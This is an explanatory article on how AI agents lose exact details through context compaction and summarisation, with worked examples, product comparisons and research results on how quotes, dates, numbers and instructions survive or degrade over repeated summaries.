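# How AI agents lose exact details from memory, and how they can recover the originals

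## Where an agent's memories are kept, and in what form

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read files and query databases until it has finished a task. A task can take minutes or hours, or spread over many sessions, but the model itself keeps no record of the work between steps. At each step it reads some text, then writes a message or a request to use a tool. Developers call the text a model can read at one time its context window, and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic now lists a window of 1 million tokens for several of its Claude models, but a long task can still fill it.

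Anything the model appears to remember has therefore reached it as text supplied by the harness, the program that runs the tools, stores the history and decides what goes into the context window. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an article by the company behind the coding agent Pi, describes the process. The first request to the model contains a system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions and the user's message. If the model answers with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation again. The conversation grows with each request until it no longer fits in the window and the request fails.

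In an invented example, an agent is preparing a database migration. At turn 3 the user writes "Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC", referring to a table in the database. At turn 41 a load test returns "p95 483 ms at 1,200 req/s, 7 of 50,000 requests failed". The p95 figure means that 95% of requests finished within 483 milliseconds. At turn 58 a tool returns "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7".

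If each turn adds 2,500 tokens, the history is 150,000 tokens long after 60 turns. But each request repeats the earlier turns, so the harness has sent 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or about 4.6 million tokens in total. The survey *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes this growth as quadratic in the number of turns. Providers reduce the bill by caching the part of a prompt they have already processed (according to the survey, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for a cached token), but the total still grows quadratically. This growth is a reason for a harness to shorten the history well before the window is full.

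### Originals and derived records

An original is a message or tool output exactly as the harness first recorded it. The three quoted strings in the migration example are originals. A derived record is a summary, note or extracted fact that a model wrote from originals or from other derived records. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example in which a user corrects the format of a date on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent stores the fact that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. For most purposes the fact is more useful than the three old messages, but nobody can reconstruct the messages from it.

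A record is derived because of how it was made, and it may still be accurate. A summary might contain the 18:00 instruction exactly, but someone who has only the summary cannot tell whether the model copied the sentence or reconstructed it from the general meaning.

Psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed a similar distinction for human memory. In their fuzzy-trace theory, people store an experience in parallel as a verbatim trace of its exact surface details and a gist trace of its meaning, and the verbatim trace fades sooner. A compaction summary resembles a gist trace, but a harness can keep the verbatim record for as long as there is disk space.

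### The five memory tiers

An agent's past usually sits in five places, or memory tiers, each with its own level of detail and its own cost of access.

The nearest tier consists of the recent messages that the harness keeps whole in the context window. These are originals, because the harness passes them on exactly as the user, the model and the tools wrote them. The model can read them without searching, but they take up tokens in every request. Tool outputs take up the most. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* cites a study of one coding agent, SWE-agent, in which tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn. A harness short of space will naturally cut tool outputs first, but they are also where load-test figures and error codes come from.

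Compaction replaces older history in the context window with something shorter, in practice a summary that a model writes when the harness prompts it. This summary is a derived record. It uses a few thousand tokens in place of a hundred thousand or more, and the model has it in view at every step.

Notes and extracted facts last across sessions. Anthropic describes this kind of memory as structured note-taking, in which the agent writes notes to storage outside the window and reads them back later. Such notes are derived records, but harnesses often load them next to text that a person wrote. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a session by loading both CLAUDE.md, a file of the user's instructions, and "auto memory", which holds the model's own notes. Both arrive as plain text in the same window. If the harness loads notes in full, they use tokens at every step; otherwise, the agent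 needs a tool call to search for them. The agent also has to write the notes in time. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a setting that warns the model to save content to memory before a compaction begins.

The archive is a store outside the context window that keeps originals unchanged. The harness writes to it automatically, so no model has to judge in advance what will matter. In OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, the full conversation stays on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees on the next turn. An archive uses no tokens until the agent looks something up. A lookup requires a tool call, uses tokens for whatever it returns, and may miss what the agent needs. The agent also has to suspect that there is something to look up, and it needs a tool for searching the archive, since without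 one only people who read the logs can use what is stored there.

The last tier is the workspace, meaning the files, databases and services the agent works on. The agent, its users and other programs may all change it. A file in the workspace shows the present state, so it is neither an original nor a derived record of what happened earlier in the task. Reading it takes a tool call and uses tokens for the result. In the migration example, the agent can query billing_ledger to see what the table holds now, but it can't find the user's ban on early writes there.

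### One compaction, step by step

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, write compaction as a formula:

Ĥ = LLM(H ⊕ p)

Here H is the conversation so far, p is an instruction to summarise it, ⊕ means that the harness appends p to H, and Ĥ is the shorter history that replaces H. Real harnesses also determine when to summarise and how much of H to leave unsummarised.

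At turn 60, the migration agent might be running in a harness that compacts its context above 150,000 tokens and keeps the latest 20,000 whole. The 150,000 figure is the default trigger for one form of Anthropic's compaction, according to AWS's *Compaction*, Amazon's guide to the feature for Claude models on its cloud service. Pi keeps the latest 20,000 tokens by default.

The next request, including the system prompt, tool definitions and history, exceeds the limit of 150,000 tokens, so the harness stops ordinary work to compact the history. A lower limit causes more frequent interruptions. Cim and colleagues tested two small open models at several limits. At 16,000 tokens, compaction occurred 15 times per run and took 51% of the running time for gpt-oss-20B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. At 96,000 tokens, it occurred twice and took about 9% and 14.5%, but each summary had to cover six times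 as much text.

In Pi's *Compaction Reference*, the harness chooses where to cut the conversation by counting back 20,000 tokens from the newest message. At 2,500 tokens a turn, the cut falls just before turn 53. The error code from turn 58 comes after the cut and is safe, but the instruction from turn 3 and the load test from turn 41 are not. OpenClaw also moves the cut if it would separate a tool call from its result.

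The harness sends turns 1 to 52 to a model with a prompt for a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* prints the company's default prompt, which states that the summary will replace the raw history and includes the instruction "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't request exact wording or figures. If developers write their own prompt, it replaces the default completely. Pi's prompt specifies sections on the goal, the progress and the key decisions. Earendil explains that Pi sends the job as a standalone request, so a different model from the one that did the work can write the summary.

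**Summary.** The model might return this, also invented: "Billing tables are off limits until the evening. The load test went well, with p95 under 500 ms and almost no failures." Both sentences are true, but "evening" doesn't specify an hour or time zone, and nobody can check "almost no failures" against a requirement of, say, at most 5 failures in 50,000.

After summarising, the harness assembles a new context window from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary, turns 53 to 60 and whatever the user writes next. The model now sees only this window, and nothing in it shows where a number has been lost. In a sample response in AWS's guide, the summarising call reads 180,000 tokens and writes 3,500, and the next ordinary step reads 23,000. Rebuilding the cache offsets part of this saving. Caching works only when the beginning of the input matches exactly, so the provider has to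 process everything from the summary onward again, including the recent turns that did not change.

### What current products keep word for word

Anthropic's API offers developers two forms of compaction. In the newer one, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends, the application chooses when to request a summary. The basic version summarises the whole conversation, and an option keeps the last few turns word for word. In the older form, the API compacts when the input reaches a set size and drops everything before the summary, so a developer who wants recent turns intact has to pause the process and reinsert them. People can read the summary in either form, but in the newer one the server signs it, and according to AWS's guide, a later request fails if anyone has altered the text. A developer who finds "19:00" in that summary where the user wrote "18:00" therefore has to add the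 right time in a separate message.

OpenAI's equivalent returns an encrypted item, which the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". When an application uses OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint, the new window can also include items retained from the old one, and OpenAI tells developers to pass the result on without pruning it. The encrypted item may well preserve "18:00 UTC" exactly, but a developer can't read it to check and can only question the agent afterwards.

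The fullest description of how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its memories comes from outside the company. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (March 2026), the context after compaction holds one summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. The summary is encrypted when Codex runs on OpenAI's service and plain text with other providers. Later versions of Codex may differ.

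Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary, then reloads most of what it had loaded at startup. It also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. The re-read files have their current contents, which may differ from what the agent saw earlier. Anthropic advises moving rules that must persist into the CLAUDE.md file at the root of the project, because rules that load only alongside particular files are summarized with the rest of the conversation.

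GitHub says its Copilot CLI, another coding agent, keeps the user's original instructions and the current state of plans and to-do lists alongside its summary.

The table applies these descriptions to the migration agent at turn 60. It is an inference from documentation, and nobody has run the test.

| Product, default settings unless noted | Turn 3: user's instruction | Turn 41: load test | Turn 58: error code |
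|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interface | summary only | summary only | summary only |
| The same, with recent turns kept | summary only | summary only | word for word |
| OpenAI's interface | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Codex, after Vaughan | word for word, if the user has written under 20,000 tokens since | summary only | summary only |
| Claude Code | summary only, unless also in the root CLAUDE.md | summary only | summary only |
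| Pi | summary only | summary only | word for word |
| Copilot CLI | probably word for word | summary only | summary only, unless it arrived during compaction |

Codex and Pi each set aside 20,000 tokens to preserve different parts of a conversation. Codex's allowance covers user messages but no tool output. Because users tend to write short messages, it may reach back to the start of a task. Pi's allowance covers all messages and tool output, but only from the last few turns. No product in the table is documented as keeping the load-test result.

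Some methods shorten the history without paraphrasing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears old tool results from the window but keeps the record of each call. This suits results that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of an unchanged file, but not the results of a load test, which would return different numbers if run again. OpenAI describes trimming, in which the harness drops older turns and keeps the last few verbatim. Trimming never distorts a detail, but if the harness kept eight turns, the migration agent would have the exact error code and no trace of the ban on early writes.

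### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the migration agent writes to billing_ledger at 17:40 UTC, against the user's instruction. Three different failures could cause this, and the user will see any of them as forgetting. The agent's memory may never have stored the relevant detail of the instruction, or it may have stored the detail but failed to retrieve it. The instruction may also have been in the context window when the model acted, but the model did not follow it.

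Du's formal description of an agent helps to keep these apart. In slightly simplified form:

action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

new M = U(M, x, action, feedback)

M is the memory, x is the latest input, and g is the set of current goals. The function R reads from memory, U writes to it and tidies it, and π is the model that chooses what to do. If a detail was never stored, the fault is in U. If it was stored but not found, the fault is in R, and if the model was given the detail but ignored it, the fault is in π.

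U usually fails during compaction, when the summary omits a detail that no other tier holds. If an archive still has the detail, the omission is less serious, and the problem moves to R, where the search query is often the difficulty. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the log may share almost no words with the question, so a search for similar sentences returns something else.

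The evidence that models overlook text in their input is solid but old. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models, including the long-outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, answered questions from a set of documents. Accuracy was about 75% when the right document came first and about 55% when it was tenth of twenty. The survey also cites a 2025 report by the company Chroma, which tested 18 later models and found that every one did worse as its input grew. How much worse depends heavily on the model and the task. Neither study includes a model from 2026, so a builder should measure the effect on the model in use before relying on either study's results.

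To tell the three apart in a particular case, a developer needs the last request the harness sent before the mistake and whatever the agent has in storage. If "18:00 UTC" appears in that request, the model had the instruction and ignored it, so improving the archive will not help. If it appears only in the archive or the notes, the search failed or never happened. If it appears nowhere, the memory lost it, and better search cannot recover it. This check is incomplete when the request contains an encrypted summary, because the string may be in the part the developer cannot read.

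## What one round of compression does to quotes, numbers and tool outputs

A single summary can remove a detail such as "18:00 UTC" from everything an agent has stored. It can also keep a detail but change it, which is often worse because the agent will probably use a wrong figure, whereas it may look for a missing one.

### Kinds of damage

The table shows what one summary could do to the three originals in the migration example. All of the summaries are invented.

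| Damage | Original | What the summary might contain | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" | "The remaining checks finished." | The agent has no reason to look at shard 7. |
| Lost qualifier | "Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC" | "Do not write to billing_ledger." | The agent never migrates the table. |
| Lost negation | The same instruction | "Write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC." | The agent does what the user ruled out. |
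| Rounding | "p95 483 ms" | "p95 about 500 ms" | The agent cannot tell whether the result meets a limit of 490 ms. |
| Lost unit | "1,200 req/s" | "1,200 requests" | A rate looks like a total. |
| Lost source or date | The instruction from turn 3 | "There is a rule against early writes to billing_ledger." | The agent does not know who made the rule or how long it lasts. |
| Merged items | The load test and the error code | "The load test failed with E4127 on shard 7." | The agent looks for the wrong cause. |
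| Invented detail | "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" | "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7 after 30 seconds" | Someone changes a setting because of a made-up number. |

A lost unit can distort a much later calculation. If compression changes "1,200 req/s" to "1,200 requests", the agent may divide the 7 failures by 1,200 and report a failure rate of 0.58%, about 40 times the true rate of 0.014%.

Dates are easy to lose because they often aren't in the text itself. At turn 3 the user typed a time but no day, and only the harness's record shows when the message arrived. If a model summarises only the text, a later reader can't tell whether the ban covered one evening or every evening.

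Merged items are hard to catch by searching for exact strings. For example, the error code and shard number in "The load test failed with E4127 on shard 7" both appear in the originals, but the load test did not produce that error.

A model may invent a detail while writing the summary, or later, when it answers a question from a summary that lacks the detail it needs. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) call the second case a substitution failure in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*. They warn that guessed values often look valid, so later steps treat them as facts.

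Some details are more likely to disappear than others. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) measured this on LoCoMo, a set of ten long, machine-generated conversations with about 2,000 questions on what the speakers said. Claude Haiku 4.5 condensed parts of each conversation into paragraphs of three to five sentences. Its instructions were to preserve facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and plans, with no mention of dates. Only 3% of the 952 dates, times and durations survived word for word, compared with 8% of names and 5% of events. In one example, a speaker mentions going to a support group on 7 May and talking there for about ten minutes. The summary recorded the visit and how she felt about it, but left out the date and the duration.

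Kyrkewood then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to keep all dates, times, durations and ages verbatim. Their survival rate rose to 62%, so the model still dropped or reworded more than a third of them. The rates for names and events hardly changed. Accuracy on questions about when something happened rose from 15.6% to 47.0%. The survival rate counts only exact matches, so it treats a correctly paraphrased date as lost, but the better answers suggest that much of the earlier loss was real.

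Tao An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, found a related pattern when a model extracted facts from the same conversations. The model tended to miss relative dates such as "last Tuesday" and things that a speaker had only implied. It sometimes missed a negative preference or reversed it.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Petrov and colleagues describe the limits of compression with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

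I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X)

X is the original history, Z is a compressed record made from it, and A is the correct answer to a later question. I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another on average. The compressed record can't contain more information about the answer than the original history.

For example, suppose the load test could have produced any number of failures from 0 to 49,999, all equally likely. The original output gives the exact count, which contains log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits of information. A summary that only places the count within a range of 50 possible values contains log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. The missing 5.6 bits are the information needed to identify the exact count among those 50 values. Even a more capable model can't work it out from the range alone.

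The inequality applies only to a record that a model writes from the history alone, because an agent that opens a file or runs a query gains new information. It also covers only what a text contains, not how well a model will use it.

The inequality also doesn't prove that a particular summary has lost anything. A summary that copies "7 of 50,000 requests failed" keeps everything about the failure count, so the two sides of the inequality are equal for that question. Loss is unavoidable when the exact details need more space than the summary has.

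Suppose a history contains 400 exact values, such as timings, identifiers and error codes, and each takes 8 tokens. A 2,000-token summary can hold at most 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 of them, even if it contains nothing else, so it must leave out at least 150. Values that follow a rule, such as a run of consecutive shard numbers, could fit in less space, but measurements and error codes rarely follow one.

If a later question required a value picked at random, there would be a 62.5% chance that the summary contained it. The chance that the summary contained the values needed for ten such questions would be 0.625¹⁰, or about 1%.

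A good summariser would not choose which values to keep at random, but it has to choose before it knows what the user will ask. At turn 60, the 7 failures look unimportant because the load test seemed to go well. They become important at turn 90 if the user mentions that the release rules allow at most 5. According to Petrov and colleagues, summaries preserve what is prominent and makes a coherent story. Later questions often depend on less prominent details, including exact values, units, timestamps and rejected options.

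Petrov and colleagues propose a schema, a predefined list of the fields that the memory must hold. Their software can then detect when a record is missing a required field. This makes sense when somebody can predict which details will be needed, such as a customer's address or the status of an order. A schema would have saved the failure count only if somebody had included a field for it. Petrov and colleagues work for xmemory, whose product uses this design.

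### Original text against extracted facts

An tested whether derived records are worse than originals for answering questions by keeping the pipeline fixed and changing only the stored text.

In one version, the pipeline cut each conversation into overlapping passages of 512 characters and stored them unchanged, with markers for the turn and session date. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read 40 turns at a time and extracted decisions, tasks, key facts, events and relationships, each with a supporting quote. The remaining steps were the same. A search program found 30 candidates in the store, a second program ranked them, and GPT-4o answered the question from the 15 ranked highest. GPT-4o-mini then compared the answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect.

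An ran this on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval-S, which gives each of 500 questions its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens.

| Test | Original passages | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, main set of 699 questions | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| LoCoMo, 841 questions about single facts | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | 67.4% | 45.4% |
| LoCoMo, main set, with Claude models | 53.9% | 33.2% |

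On the main LoCoMo set, 154 questions were answerable only with the original passages and 43 only with the extracted facts. GPT-4o scored 59.9% with the whole conversation in its context window, so searching for passages lost some accuracy too. On LongMemEval-S, the passages did better than the 60.6% that LongMemEval reports for GPT-4o with the full history, although different judges marked the two sets of answers.

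An also tested a running summary, which is closer to what a coding agent does when it compacts its context. It scored 5.7% on the main LoCoMo set, barely above the 5.0% for keeping only the last five turns. The pipeline rewrote the summary every 40 turns, so the score reflects repeated compression as well as a single round.

The extraction pipeline was CogCanvas, An's own system, so An had no obvious reason to want it to lose. Its prompt even included examples resembling the LoCoMo conversations. When An replaced them with unrelated examples, the score was 28.5%, almost the same as before.

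#### The planted-fact test

In another test, An planted four facts in each of 50 artificial conversations, compressed the history at turn 40, and then asked about the facts. One was an instruction at turn 3 to "use type hints everywhere". (Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of data each part expects.) The summary became "The user prefers a consistent code style with type hints." It dropped "everywhere", so a programmer could follow the summary and still leave some of the code without hints.

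Answers from summaries contained the exact wording of the planted fact 14% of the time, compared with 91% for answers from stored passages. An ran the two versions about six months apart, but repeated runs of the same setup differed by less than four points. Correct paraphrases counted as failures.

Extracted facts did slightly better than passages here, at 93%, because each came with a quote. On questions that required combining several planted facts, they scored 81%, against about 25% for the matching passage pipeline and 55.5% for a simpler passage search. An had written each planted fact as a single clear statement that fitted one of the extractor's categories. Extraction therefore works well when the extractor recognises what matters. In ordinary conversation the extractor often misses what matters, and a quote can't help with a fact that was never extracted.

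#### Checking other explanations

Original passages are longer than extracted facts, so GPT-4o had more text to read when it was given passages. When An gave it 60 extracted facts instead of 15, its score rose only from 28.0% to 29.2%. Removing the overlap between passages left the score for passages at 42.8%. Using GPT-4o as the extractor made no difference on a subset of 185 questions, and switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 widened the gap between passages and facts.

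Other changes produced similar results. Turning off a graph that linked related items barely changed the score for original passages. The gap between original passages and extracted facts was 14.3 points when the system searched by meaning alone, without matching keywords, and 14.7 points when it extracted facts from whole sessions instead of 40-turn batches. An also ran the official software for Mem0, a widely known system for extracting memories. It scored 54.7% on a larger set of 1,540 LoCoMo questions, compared with 69.9% for original passages.

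Passage length accounted for part of the gap. When An stored the original text in pieces about as long as a sentence, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 36.2%, with the same total amount of text in the prompt. That drop is 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap in those runs. With a similar number of tokens, the short original pieces still scored higher than the extracted facts, 32.2% to 26.5%.

To find where the facts were lost, An looked at 58 questions that only the passages had answered and whose answer appeared in a single turn of the conversation. For 17 of them, no extracted record contained the answer. For another 23, the answer survived only in surrounding text that the extractor had copied as context. For the remaining 18, the extractor had recorded the fact, but the pipeline did not retrieve it. In Du's formula, the 17 are clear failures of U, the function that writes to memory, and the 18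 are failures of R, the function that reads from it.

#### Cost and limits

Extracted facts were shorter than passages, so answering the 699 questions with them cost less, $2.33 compared with $3.84. But passages produced more correct answers, so the costs per 1,000 correct answers were close, at $11.90 for facts and $12.50 for passages. When An recalculated the costs with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, facts became more expensive than passages, at $0.27 compared with $0.23, because the cost of extracting them stayed the same.

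Original passages did worse than facts on questions whose answers weren't in the conversation. On LoCoMo's 446 such questions, GPT-4o correctly said that the information was missing only 6.5% of the time with passages and 15.0% with facts. The passages more often supplied a related detail, which GPT-4o then gave as the answer. When An added a check on whether the retrieved text contained enough evidence, GPT-4o-mini's correct refusals with passages rose from 10.8% to 59.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%.

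The study covers one format for extracted facts, and its main experiment indexes a conversation once and then answers each question separately. Another experiment made the same change inside a simple agent that moved old turns to an archive, and the original turns again scored higher, at 24.0% to 13.2%. But all of the test questions are about chats, mostly machine-generated, with no load tests or lock timeouts, so applying the results to tool outputs requires some inference.

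The models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Anthropic has since released successors to the Claude models in the rerun. A newer extractor might miss less, but the rerun provides little evidence of this, since the better models gained more from the original passages than from the extracted facts.

### Where extracted facts do better

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026), a second study on LoCoMo, seems to contradict An's findings. It compared a system that extracts facts with one that searches the transcript. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every question with both systems, and another company's model, Kimi-K2.6, marked the answers. On 1,539 questions in four categories, the fact-extraction system scored 71.4% and the transcript-search system 64.6%. The fact-extraction system also retrieved 34% fewer tokens.

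Most of the advantage came from questions about when something happened, on which the facts scored 71.7% and the transcript 46.1%. These questions accounted for 82 of the fact system's overall lead of 105 questions.

When a speaker said she had painted a sunrise "last year", the extractor had the session date and stored the year as 2022. The transcript search often returned the passage without that date, so the model answered "last year". In other cases it answered "next month" or "yesterday".

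This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the two systems started with different information. The extractor had the session date, while the passage that reached the model often lacked it. An's results fit this explanation. On questions about time, original passages with session dates scored 50.2%, compared with 31.2% for extracted facts and 14.0% to 16.5% for simpler passage searches without dates. The simpler searches also differed in other ways, so the dates may not explain the whole gap.

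The fact system lost its advantage when the answer depended on wording. In an example from Edogun and colleagues, a speaker calls a novel gripping, and the extractor records that the speaker read it but drops "gripping". In the four main categories, the fact system scored 7.5 to 9.6 points higher when the reference answer had up to eight words, and 3.1 points lower when it was longer. Only 228 answers were longer, and the 3.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

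A fifth category of 446 questions offers stronger but doubtful support for the loss on wording. The transcript scored 50.4% on these questions and the facts 35.9%, but they appear to be the same 446 questions that An treats as unanswerable. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), an analysis of memory benchmarks, found that 444 of them have no correct reference answer. LoCoMo does supply a "trap" answer for these questions, but An deliberately withheld it from the model that marked the responses.

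Edogun and colleagues describe the questions as answerable, but their reference answers look like the trap answers. In one example, the fact system answered that Caroline had not gone camping with her family. The marking model rejected this because the reference answer described roasting marshmallows and going on a hike. Elsewhere in the paper, a different speaker, Melanie, is planning a camping trip. If the question was a trap, the rejected answer was probably right. The transcript's higher score would then partly measure how often using it led to the trap answer, the same weakness An found with original passages.

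The studies also differ in what they gave the model. Edogun's system provided up to 20 extracted facts and the five original turns behind the highest-ranked ones, while An's provided the facts with short supporting quotes. This difference may explain the results on the 841 single-fact questions. The two papers use different names for this category because LoCoMo's own paper and code are inconsistent, as *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) documents.

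| 841 LoCoMo questions about single facts | Original text | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| An | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| Edogun and colleagues | 80.3% | 79.8%, with up to five original turns |

The models and extraction methods also differ, so the original turns may not account for all of the improvement. But An tested a store containing both passages and facts, which scored 42.5% on the main LoCoMo set and 64.6% on LongMemEval-S, neither significantly different from passages alone. The two studies are therefore compatible if extracted facts are useful additions to dated originals but poor replacements for them.

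Studies still disagree on whether extracted facts help with questions that combine several sessions. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) reports that LongMemEval found them helpful for these questions, even though they reduced accuracy overall. An found that original passages outperformed extracted facts on such questions, 62.8% to 34.7%. The effect probably depends on how a system extracts facts and searches for them.

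### How accuracy changes with the compression ratio

An also measured how quickly accuracy falls as less of the original text survives, by deleting random tokens from the stored passages without changing the rest of the pipeline. With the full text, GPT-4o answered 43.9% of the main LoCoMo questions correctly. An then reduced the share of tokens kept in four steps, ending at a fifth, and accuracy fell to 35.5%, 23.9%, 14.6% and 9.0%.

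Real compression tools are more selective. When the test was repeated with a tool that tries to remove the least useful words, keeping 75% of the text barely reduced accuracy, from 47.4% with the full text to 46.9%. Keeping 50% reduced it to 36.9%. Some words in a conversation are evidently dispensable, but the tool had begun to remove important ones by the time it had halved the text.

Compaction compresses text much more than that, by about 51 to 1 in the sample response in AWS's guide. Research on storing text as images has measured accuracy at ratios closer to this. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that reads a picture of a page and writes out the text. The picture can use far fewer tokens than the words on it. According to the paper, the model recovered text with about 97% precision at ratios of up to 10 to 1, and about 60% at nearly 20 to 1.

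In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) retested the model on the same collection of pages and on pages of similar length made of random letters. The table gives results for the model's smallest setting. The ratios are approximate and assume 64 image tokens per page.

| Text tokens on the page | Compression ratio | Precision on ordinary pages | Precision on random letters |
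|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 10 to 1 | 95.9% | 26.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 15 to 1 | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 20 to 1 | 58.7% | 11.2% |
| 2,400–2,500 | 38 to 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The results for ordinary pages are close to those in the original paper. The full set of measurements is less smooth than these four rows. Precision rises to 76.7% at 1,400 to 1,500 tokens, then falls again.

Random letters were much harder to recover, even at 10 to 1 compression. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model guesses likely words when it can't read the text. When they scrambled the letters of "repeated" into "eepetadr", the model wrote "expected". Average precision on random letters was 19.8% at the smallest setting and 61.7% at a larger one, which uses more image tokens per page.

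These percentages don't transfer directly to compaction, because compaction usually produces a written summary and an error message is more predictable than a page of random letters. But the same kind of guessing could damage a tool output. If "timeout" were missing from "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7", a model could probably restore it from the surrounding words. It could hardly infer "E4127" that way, and a wrong code would look as plausible as the right one.

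## What happens when summaries are summarised again

A long task can trigger compaction many times. At the second compaction, the harness sends the model the first summary followed by the turns since then, without the early originals. The model therefore can't restore a detail that the first summary left out, and if the first summary changed a detail, the model copies the changed version as fact.

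In the migration example, the compaction at turn 60 leaves about 23,000 tokens in the window, including a summary of about 3,000. The history reaches the 150,000-token limit again around turns 111 and 162. The table shows how the three originals might change over three summaries, all of them invented.

| Original | Compaction at turn 60 | Compaction at turn 111 | Compaction at turn 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
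| "Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC" | "Billing tables are off limits until the evening." | "Leave the billing tables until the evening." | "The billing tables are scheduled for the evening." |
| "p95 483 ms at 1,200 req/s, 7 of 50,000 requests failed" | "The load test went well, with p95 under 500 ms and almost no failures." | "The load test passed with p95 under 500 ms." | "Load testing is complete." |
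| "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" | Still word for word, as a recent message | "One shard had a lock timeout." | "There were some timeouts." |

Each summary is a fair paraphrase of the one before it. But by turn 162 the user's ban has become a timetable, and an agent that is ahead of schedule might decide it can start early. In the summary at turn 111, the load test "passed", although nobody had set a pass mark, and the model that writes the next summary can't tell that this word was an earlier model's interpretation.

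The data processing inequality applies to each pass, so a summary cannot contain more information about the early turns than the one before it, unless later turns repeat what was lost. For example, if the user repeats the 18:00 rule at turn 90, the second summary can include it even if the first left it out. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details over several passes "summarization drift".

### A formula for survival

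If a detail has the same probability p of surviving each compaction, whatever happened in earlier ones, its probability of surviving k compactions is pᵏ. A detail with a 90% chance each time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten. For a 95% chance of surviving ten, p would have to be about 99.5%.

The formula assumes that all details are equally likely to survive and that every compaction is equally harmful, but neither assumption holds up well in experiments.

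### Three rules over thirty compactions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an agent's rules survive in realistic coding work. It used tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. The task prompt sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation.

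The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The researchers set it to replace the whole history with a summary at each compaction. After that, a rule stayed in the context window only if the summary restated it. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary separately and marked which rules it contained. One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed closely. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had counted a rule as kept and the researcher had not, so the real losses may be slightly larger than reported.

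The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, so p = 1 − 0.92 ÷ 3, or about 0.69. If p stayed constant, the average number missing after k compactions would be 3 × (1 − 0.69ᵏ). The table compares this prediction with the measurements.

| Compaction | Rules missing, measured | Predicted with a constant rate | Predicted with one sturdy and two fragile rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
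| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 | 2.18 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 | 2.26 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 | 2.45 |

If rules were lost at a constant rate, almost none would be left by the tenth compaction, but on average about one remained. The last column shows a possible explanation, in which one rule has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction and the other two have a 55% chance. These percentages are invented, but they give the right average at the first compaction and come much closer than a constant rate to the later measurements. The fragile rules disappear early, while the sturdy one usually survives. Any mixture of sturdy and fragile details will, on average, retain at least as much as a constant rate predicts, because if p is a detail's chance of surviving one compaction and k is the number of compactions, the average of pᵏ is never lower than the average p raised to the power k.

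Rules may also be most likely to get lost in the first compaction, when the model has to pick them out of one message followed by well over 100,000 tokens of work. If it puts them in a list of constraints, the next compaction starts with that list in a short summary, where they are probably easier to find. This is a guess that the experiment did not test.

The number of rules lost varied even more by model than by rule. On average, a summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, one by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. These figures count every rule absent from a summary, so a rule lost at the first compaction counts again at each later one. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules from 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted all three.

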